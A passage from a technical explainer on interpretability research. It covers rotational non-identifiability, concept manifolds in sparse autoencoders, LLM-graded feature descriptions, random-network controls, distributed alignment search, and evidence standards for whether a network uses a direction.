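plus a constant. Two perpendicular columns with squared lengths of 4 and 1 give ½ log(5 × 2) = 1.15. Rotating the hidden axes by 45 degrees makes both squared lengths 2.5, and the total rises to ½ log(3.5 × 3.5) = 1.25. The loss is lowest when the columns are perpendicular, which is the condition that PCA uses to choose its axes.

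The VAE therefore shares PCA's weaknesses. It can't be used to determine which rotation is correct in the six-test example, and its axes match the real causes only if those causes have perpendicular effects. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) explicitly assumes that the causes have perpendicular effects, and shows that this assumption excludes many false solutions, including those from Darmois's construction. Buchholz and colleagues prove that if a locally orthogonal decoder's behaviour is fixed near the edges of the hidden variables' range, it can't be gradually deformed into another such decoder that produces the same data. Whether entirely separate solutions exist is an open question.

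### How much do trained networks twist?

In a language model, the layers after an activation act as the decoder. Only a linear map and the softmax follow the last hidden layer, so a nonlinear twist there would generally change the predictions. A twist in an earlier layer might not, because later layers could learn to undo it.

In practice, separate training runs seem to reach similar solutions among the many that would work equally well. In McCann's comparison of small Pythia models, one model's sparse autoencoder could reconstruct another model's activations well after a single rotation. If the models had differed by the 45-degree twist, no linear map could have worked nearly as well. The twist is therefore a greater problem for claims that learned features match the real variables than for claims that they are reproducible, since every run could learn the same distorted version of those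 variables.

### A concept with no axis

Suppose that a language model represents the days of the week as seven equally spaced points on a circle of radius one. If a is the angle of a day, its coordinates are cos a and sin a. The varimax criterion depends on the variance of the squared coordinates. The average of cos²a over the seven days is 1/2. To average the fourth powers, use the identity

cos⁴a = 3/8 + ½ cos 2a + ⅛ cos 4a

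The last two terms add up to zero over the seven days, whichever way the axes point, so the average is 3/8. The variance of the squares is then

3/8 − (1/2)² = 1/8

on each axis at every rotation, whereas the six tests had a clear maximum. The data determine the plane that contains the circle but give varimax no reason to prefer any axes within it.

PCA can't identify the axes either, since the variance is 1/2 in every direction. The points are far from Gaussian, but their kurtosis is 1.5 in every direction, so an ICA method based on kurtosis can't choose between directions. The first six powers of the projections each have the same average at all angles. A criterion that used higher powers could choose an axis through one of the days, but it would score all seven days equally. Real activations would be less regular, so varimax would return some pair of axes, but small irregularities would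 determine which pair.

The circle also shows that the number of factors can differ from the number of hidden variables. A single variable, the day, determines both coordinates. The coordinates are uncorrelated, but they are not independent because their squares always add up to one. A factor analyst who counted two factors would correctly identify the dimension of the plane but overcount the causes.

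In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found such shapes in layer 19 of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. A manifold is a smooth curve, surface or higher-dimensional equivalent. The days formed a circle, years a helix, and temperatures and ages a line. Colours formed a bowl-shaped surface on which hue ran around a circle. Moving an activation from the average for one value towards the next changed the model's predictions smoothly, which suggests the shapes are not just a product of how PCA displays the data.

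### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues model each activation as a sum of points from a few manifolds. A concept with a single direction is the special case in which the manifold is a straight ray. They distinguish several ways an SAE could represent the other cases.

An SAE captures a manifold if one small group of atoms reconstructs all of it. For the days of the week, the same atoms would be active for every day, and their coefficients would trace the circle. An SAE tiles a manifold if different atoms cover different parts. In the extreme case, which Bhalla and colleagues call shattering, each day has its own atom and the atoms are almost never active together. In dilution, many atoms cover overlapping stretches of the week, and no small group reconstructs the whole circle.

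They prove a condition for capture. Suppose that a manifold lies in a k-dimensional subspace, that some k atoms span this subspace, and that the largest absolute cosine μ between two atoms meets the earlier coherence condition for k active atoms, here rearranged:

μ < 1/(2k − 1)

If the SAE reconstructs the manifold accurately, an idealised encoder that searches for the best atoms will capture the manifold with a similar error. For a circle, k = 2 and μ must be below 1/3.

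The theorem assumes that suitable atoms already exist, but finding them is the main thing training would have to achieve. It also allows negative coefficients, which most SAEs do not. With non-negative coefficients, two atoms can represent only points in the wedge between them, so covering a circle centred on zero takes at least three atoms in its plane. Any three directions in a plane include two with an absolute cosine of at least 0.5, which is already too high. With seven atoms, one for each day of the week, neighbouring atoms have a cosine of 0.62.

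Three atoms also show how tiling could make features unstable across seeds. If one seed produces three atoms 120 degrees apart and another produces the same three rotated by 60 degrees, both sets can reconstruct every point on the circle with at most two active atoms. But each atom in the second set has a cosine of only 0.5 with its nearest atom in the first, so the usual threshold of 0.7 would count none of them as recovered. This is a small, exact case of what Gerasimov and colleagues suspected when they found that unstable atoms spanned similar subspaces in different runs.

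Bhalla and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data made from 48 manifolds of eight types, including circles, spheres and helices, in a 128-dimensional space. Each observation was the sum of points from four manifolds. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms and between 3 and 25 active at once. Capture was best with about four active atoms. It declined with fewer, and also with more, as the SAEs moved into dilution. Even the best capture must have been partial, because four of these manifolds together span about ten dimensions on average, and four active atoms can span only four.

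On Llama, they trained five types of SAE with 32,768 or 65,536 atoms. For each manifold, they added atoms one at a time and measured how much of its variance the group explained. The explained variance kept rising well beyond the number of atoms that the manifold's dimension would require, a sign of dilution. Individual atoms responded to limited stretches of a manifold. On the manifold representing calendar years, some atoms tracked the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, and others tracked the decade. These atoms had recognisable meanings, but none represented the year as a whole.

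### Regrouping the atoms after training

If the atoms of one concept are scattered through the dictionary, a researcher can try to collect them again. Similar directions are a poor guide, because atoms that span a plane may be perpendicular, and atoms on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which atoms are active together. They set sᵢ to 1 if atom i is active and to −1 if it is not, then fit the Ising model, which physicists devised to study magnets:

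p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

The first sum runs over pairs of atoms. hᵢ accounts for how often atom i is active in general, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two atoms once the others are taken into account. The link is positive when the atoms tend to be active together, as in capture, and negative when they tend to exclude each other, as separate atoms for Monday and Tuesday would. Both kinds of link indicate a shared concept, so the method groups atoms by the absolute value of Jᵢⱼ.

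Bhalla and colleagues compared the Ising model with four other measures on nine atoms, the three most relevant to each of colours, days and temperature. The Ising model and a simpler measure, the probability that one atom is active given that another is, separated the groups most clearly. Cosine similarity and ordinary correlation failed to separate them. This was an easy test because it used only nine atoms, chosen with the help of labels. Applied to a whole SAE without labels, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group that tracks uncertainty in scientific measurements, which nobody had been looking for. Bhalla and colleagues still call the approach a workaround, because atoms that respond to several concepts make the groups less distinct.

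Bhalla and colleagues also compared different SAEs trained on the same Llama activations. The atoms' directions matched poorly, and so did their coefficients on random text, but the coefficients matched well on inputs from a single manifold. They conclude that SAEs share geometric structures rather than features. This is plausible, but any two SAEs that reconstruct the same circle accurately must preserve much of its shape, so some agreement was guaranteed. The SAEs were also of different types, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the disagreement between seeds comes from manifolds.

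### The linear model and the network, point by point

How a network differs from a factor model depends on whether we want to identify the hidden variables that produced its data or describe its activations.

| | Gaussian factor model | Hidden variables behind a flexible decoder | Circular concept in a network's activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which changes are free? | One rotation or reflection of all factors | Any smooth one-to-one change that preserves the distribution, including twists | Any rotation of the axes in the plane, or a different set of atoms around the circle |
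| What do the data determine? | The correlations and the subspace that the loadings span | The distribution of the data, but not the hidden variables | The plane, and the order and spacing of the points |
| Does a non-Gaussian shape fix the axes? | Yes, up to signed permutations, if the factors are independent | No | No, if the points are evenly spaced |
| What can alignment undo? | Rotations, reorderings and sign changes between fits | Linear differences between runs, but not twists | A rotation or reflection of the circle, but not the replacement of three atoms by seven |

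Alignment can still be useful for a circle. If two networks both represent the days of the week in a circle, the seven days serve as matched points, and Procrustes alignment can map one circle onto the other. Monday in one network then lines up with Monday in the other, even though neither axis of the plane has a meaning of its own.

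## Is an aligned direction interpretable, and does the network use it?

A direction that appears in every training run may not represent anything a person can name, and the later layers of the network may not use it. To show that a direction is interpretable, researchers need a description that predicts when it is active. To show that the network uses it, they need to change the activation along that direction and observe the effect on the output. Random directions can do surprisingly well on both tests.

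### How language models grade descriptions

A dictionary can have tens of thousands of atoms, too many to inspect by hand, so researchers ask language models to describe them and then grade the descriptions. In a typical procedure, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*) collect up to 15 texts for each atom that activate it most and ask GPT-4o mini for a short description. They then show a second GPT-4o mini the description and 100 test texts, half of which activate the atom. The score is the share of texts that the second model classifies correctly, so guessing gives about 0.5.

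Other scores require more detailed predictions. In fuzzing, the grader is given texts with certain words marked and judges whether those words activate the atom. In simulation, the grader predicts how active the atom is on each word, and the score is the correlation between these predictions and the true values.

A description can be much too broad and still score well. Suppose an atom responds only to the word "Paris", but the description is "names of places". All 50 active texts fit the description. If only five of the 50 random texts mention a place, the score is 95/100. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) notes the same weakness in an earlier scoring method, which rewarded broad explanations even when they were inaccurate.

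An atom's interpretability score also depends on the mix of test texts. SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, scores each atom on only 14 short passages, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025). Ten are random, so a grader that always answered "inactive" would score about 10/14, or 0.71, on a rarely active atom. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) varied the source of the texts, the random choice of examples, the model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of the descriptions, and concluded that such choices dominate the variation in scores.

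High scores also don't imply that the atoms are reproducible. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on less data often had better descriptions than the 500-million-token reference SAE, although most of their atoms had no strict match in the reference. Choosing unusually varied training data improved description scores in 79 percent of comparisons with random data, but generally made reconstruction worse.

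### Good descriptions of untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies had the weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, either throughout the network or everywhere except the matrices that represent words. As a control, the researchers fed the trained models fresh random noise for every word, so no word had a consistent vector. They scored 100 atoms from each SAE by fuzzing.

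The control scored close to chance, but in many settings the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for small models. This may explain why Trenton Bricken and colleagues, whose networks had only one layer, found in 2023 that such scores clearly separated the two.

A random network can preserve structure that is already in the text. If the vectors entering a layer are sparse combinations of atoms, x = Dc, then multiplying by any matrix W gives

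Wx = (WD)c

The atoms change but the code c stays the same, so an SAE can find an atom for a particular word even though the network has learned nothing. Nonlinearities complicate this argument, but in small experiments Heap and colleagues found that a random nonlinear network could make its inputs look even sparser.

One atom from a random network had "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark" among its top examples. It responded to "Stark", but its automatic description was about people or entities with authority. To detect atoms like this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each atom's activity was spread over different words. The spread increased in later layers of trained networks, but in random networks it was generally lower and did not increase. Only the trained networks had atoms that responded to many different words and still had accurate descriptions.

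Comparing seeds can also help, since few of the atoms that Gerasimov's group found in a random GPT-2 model were stable.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. One version froze the dictionary at random directions and trained only the encoder. Another froze the encoder's directions and trained the dictionary. A third, called soft-frozen, let each dictionary atom move during training as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stayed at or above 0.8.

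They compared these versions with ordinary SAEs on several tests. Probing measures how well the single most relevant atom predicts a concept, such as the language of a text, where chance is 0.5. Causal editing tries to change one fact without changing others. For example, replacing some of the coefficients for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" should make the model output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language spoken there. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active atoms on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

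| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen dictionary | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen dictionary | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE's descriptions scored 0.88, and the fully trained SAE's scored 0.90. With a frozen encoder, only about 30 percent of atoms scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs and that current tests can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

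The soft-frozen version comes closest to a match, but it is less random than it sounds. An atom that must keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction v can still become 0.8v + 0.6f, where f is a learned direction at right angles to v. Its cosine with f is then 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen atom has almost no chance of pointing exactly along a given feature, but a partial match may be enough to pass the tests. Two directions usually count as the same feature if their cosine is at least 0.7, so every such atom would also count as the same feature as its random starting direction.

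The strictly frozen versions did worse, especially at causal editing. The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen dictionary scored 0.554, and its gain over 0.5 was only a quarter of the trained SAE's. At layer 19, all the SAEs scored between 0.49 and 0.52, which probably means none of them edited facts successfully. Across three sets of layers and models, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

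The probing result is harder to dismiss. Single atoms from a dictionary of 73,728 random directions predicted concepts almost as well as trained atoms did. With so many atoms, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

Korznikov's group describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs, and Heap's group make a similar qualification. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports the problem in image models too, where one measure, CKNNA, rated an untrained SAE above trained ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) adds the opposite control, an artificial SAE that contains the true features of simulated data. A good benchmark should rank this SAE above all the others.

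### Labels can choose an axis

Labels can identify a direction when variance, sparsity and independence cannot. Suppose we subtract the mean activation for English texts from the mean for French texts and get a direction d. If another training run produces the same activations rotated by a matrix Q, both means rotate too, and the difference is Qd. The labels therefore identify the direction for the same concept in both runs, including its sign, without our having to align the runs separately.

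A probe is a classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to predict a label from activations. It can give a different direction from difference in means. If each group of activations is normal with the same covariance matrix C, the best linear classifier uses

w = C⁻¹d

Suppose that the French average is 1 higher than the English average on the first coordinate and the same on the second, so d = (1, 0). If both coordinates have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 within each language, w is proportional to (1, −0.8). Subtracting part of the second coordinate cancels variation that the two coordinates share. The directions d and w are 39 degrees apart, although both come from the same labels. w is better for recognising French, but d is the natural choice for moving an English activation towards the French average, because w would also lower the second coordinate.

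Researchers can use labels to find directions only for the concepts they chose to label. In the six-test example, comparing people with high and low verbal ability gives the verbal axis. Comparing people who do well on everything with people who do badly on everything gives the general axis, 45 degrees away. Both comparisons succeed, so success doesn't show which axis corresponds to a real cause. If all the French texts were also legal texts, the direction found from the labels would mix the two concepts.

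A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses what the probe found. Take a network that turns a number x into the activation (x, 0, x) and computes its output as

2h₂ + h₃

A probe can read x perfectly from the first coordinate, but changing that coordinate has no effect on the output. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how probing studies between 2016 and 2019 catalogued many kinds of information in activations, and caution that researchers must consider carefully what its presence can show.

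### Swapping coordinates between two inputs

Intervening on a direction tests directly whether the network uses it. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation from the effects of interventions. The researcher first proposes a simple algorithm that the network might follow. DAS then runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, rotates both activations, replaces some of the base's coordinates with the source's, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts only the rotation, not the network's weights, to make the output match what the algorithm would produce after the corresponding replacement. The share of these interventions that give the right output is called interchange intervention accuracy.

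Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes whether two statements are both true. Each input is 1 for true and 0 for false. The network rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees to get two hidden values, adds them and subtracts 1.8. A positive result means "true". The hypothesis is that the network stores the truth of each statement separately.

If the base is (false, true) and the source is (true, true), copying the first statement's truth value from the source to the base should change the answer to "true".

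| | Hidden values | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.342, 0.940 | −1.202 | False |
| Source | 0.598, 1.282 | 0.079 | True |
| Base with the source's first neuron | 0.598, 0.940 | −0.263 | False |
| Base with the source's first rotated coordinate | 0.598, 1.282 | 0.079 | True |

Swapping the first neuron fails because each neuron mixes the two statements. Rotating the hidden values back by 20 degrees recovers (0, 1) for the base and (1, 1) for the source. Swapping the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), from which the network computes the correct answer.

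The test does not determine the angle exactly. Because only the sign of the result matters, axes up to about 6 degrees away on one side and 3 on the other also pass every swap of a single coordinate in this example. Nor does it determine an axis's sign. If the columns of U are the chosen axes, all of length one and perpendicular to each other, the swapped activation is

h + UUᵀ(h′ − h)

where h is the base activation and h′ the source activation. Reversing an axis changes nothing, since U appears twice. If the swap uses several axes, they can also rotate among themselves, because (UR)(UR)ᵀ = UUᵀ for any orthogonal matrix R. This is the same equation that makes a factor model's loadings ambiguous. DAS can therefore find a subspace that the network uses, but the choice of axes within it remains free.

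Geiger and colleagues then applied DAS to a network that receives four objects and decides whether the first two match if and only if the last two do. When the network had 16 neurons per layer, swapping eight rotated coordinates for each of the two comparisons gave 100 percent accuracy at the first layer. The best search over groups of original neurons reached 60 percent. These are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to learn the rotation.

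A subspace can be misinterpreted even when its accuracy is perfect. In a version of the language model BERT, DAS found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word implied another, as "dog" implies "mammal". A second rotation split this subspace into parts that represented the identities of the two words, with an accuracy of up to 98 percent. The subspace therefore held the identities needed to work out the relation, rather than the relation itself. The same kind of split failed for the matching task, which supports the view that the first network had computed whether the objects matched.

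### A swap that works for the wrong reason

In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argued that a swap can change the output by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. This can happen in the network with activation (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Here h₁ varies with x but doesn't affect the output. Changing h₂ would affect the output, but h₂ is normally always 0.

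The direction (0.707, 0.707, 0) combines these two coordinates. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 3, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3). Swapping along this direction changes the base activations to (2, 1, 1), so the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, the same as the source's output. Yet the network normally computes its output from the third coordinate, which the swap doesn't change. Although the first coordinate has no effect on the output, removing it from the direction makes the swap do nothing, because the second coordinate is zero for both inputs.

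Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that Makelov's group had defined illusions so broadly that even intuitive and desirable explanations would count. They also attributed the cases found in real models to the way Makelov's group had trained and evaluated the rotations. The reply weakens the claim that these illusions are common in practice, but the small example still shows that a perfect swap is not enough. A researcher also needs to check that the altered activations resemble ones the network normally produces. In the example, the swap changed the second coordinate to 1, although it is zero for every real input.

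### Nonlinear maps can align almost anything

DAS uses rotations, but the definition of a successful alignment also allows nonlinear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that with unrestricted maps, any algorithm for a task can be aligned with any network that solves the task, under fairly mild conditions. The main ones are that different inputs always give different activations and that every output is reachable from each layer. A flexible enough map can then work like a lookup table, identifying the input that produced an activation and replacing that activation with one that gives whatever output the algorithm requires.

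The proof doesn't show whether training can find such a map or whether the map will work on new inputs, so Sutter and colleagues tested both. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names. With an eight-layer nonlinear map, Pythia 410M had nearly perfect swap accuracy on test sentences at every stage of training, including before training began, although the model started to learn the task only around step 3,000. A rotation came close to perfect accuracy only for the fully trained model.

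This is a reason to prefer rotations, but Sutter's group point out a dilemma. A rotation may miss information that a network stores in a nonlinear form, like the twisted variables in the previous section. A flexible map can find that information but may also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. Researchers who used probes had already faced this problem, because a complex probe can learn the answer itself instead of finding it in the activations.

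Random networks are a useful control for both methods, but they must be the same size as the network being studied and be tested with the same kind of map. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could not raise accuracy above chance on small random networks, but could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. A rotation of thousands of coordinates also has many adjustable parameters.

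### What happens when a feature is removed

Removing an SAE atom can also show whether the network uses it. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) first predict the effect from the weights. They multiply an atom by the matrix that produces the model's predictions, which gives a score for every token. If the top tokens are closely related, such as "freezer", "ice" and "cold", the atom should promote the concept they share. About a quarter of the atoms in Gemma 2 had a coherent meaning by this criterion.

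Liu and Deng removed 100 coherent atoms per layer from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on the text where each was most active. They compared each with another atom of matched size that was active at the same position. Removing the coherent atom changed the score of its top token more in 88 to 100 percent of pairs. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 across tests, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other atoms.

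The experiment is good evidence that the atoms affect the output, but much of the effect follows from how Liu and Deng chose them. They picked atoms whose direct contribution favours a few tokens, and this contribution reaches the output through the residual stream unless later layers cancel it. The experiment shows that later layers usually don't cancel it on these texts, though the effects could differ on others.

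Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this by removing the same atom in many contexts and comparing the resulting changes in the scores of all tokens. They used three types of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. If an atom worked like a simple control for one concept, these changes would all point in about the same direction, but they rarely did. Atoms associated with facts, such as a city's country, more often had effects confined to a few directions, while atoms associated with operations such as copying mostly had scattered effects.

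A network can use an atom even if the atom's effects are scattered. Suppose an atom helps the model copy a word from earlier in the text. Removing it lowers the score of "enlarged" in one text and "georgia" in another. The atom does the same job in both, but no fixed direction in the output describes that job. Such an atom could be interpretable and important, yet adding more of it would not promote any particular word.

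In 2025, AxBench, a benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, found that even simple baselines steered language models better than SAEs. A later reply, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, disputes this. Either way, poor steering is weak evidence that an SAE atom is meaningless, because the atom's effect may depend on context.

### Which evidence would be enough

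Different claims about a direction need different tests and controls.

| Claim | Supporting evidence | Result that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The direction is interpretable | Its description predicts activity on new texts, including pairs that differ only in the concept | Equally good descriptions from a random network, or a single word that explains all the activity |
| The network uses it | Removing or swapping it changes outputs on new inputs as the description predicts | Similar changes from other directions of equal size, or an effect that requires activations the network never normally produces |
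| This particular axis matters | It predicts activity or effects better than other axes in the same subspace | Equally good results after a random rotation within the subspace |

The third claim is the most relevant to rotation, and evidence for the first two does not establish it. In the six-test example, the verbal axis and the general axis are both easy to name, and changing a person's position along either would change the expected scores. The random rotation in the cell microscopy experiment is the right kind of control. To run the corresponding test on a network, a researcher could find a subspace with DAS, propose a meaning for each axis, and predict how swapping one axis at a time affects new inputs. If predictions based on randomly rotated axes were equally accurate, the network would use the subspace, but the names of the individual axes would be the researcher's choice.
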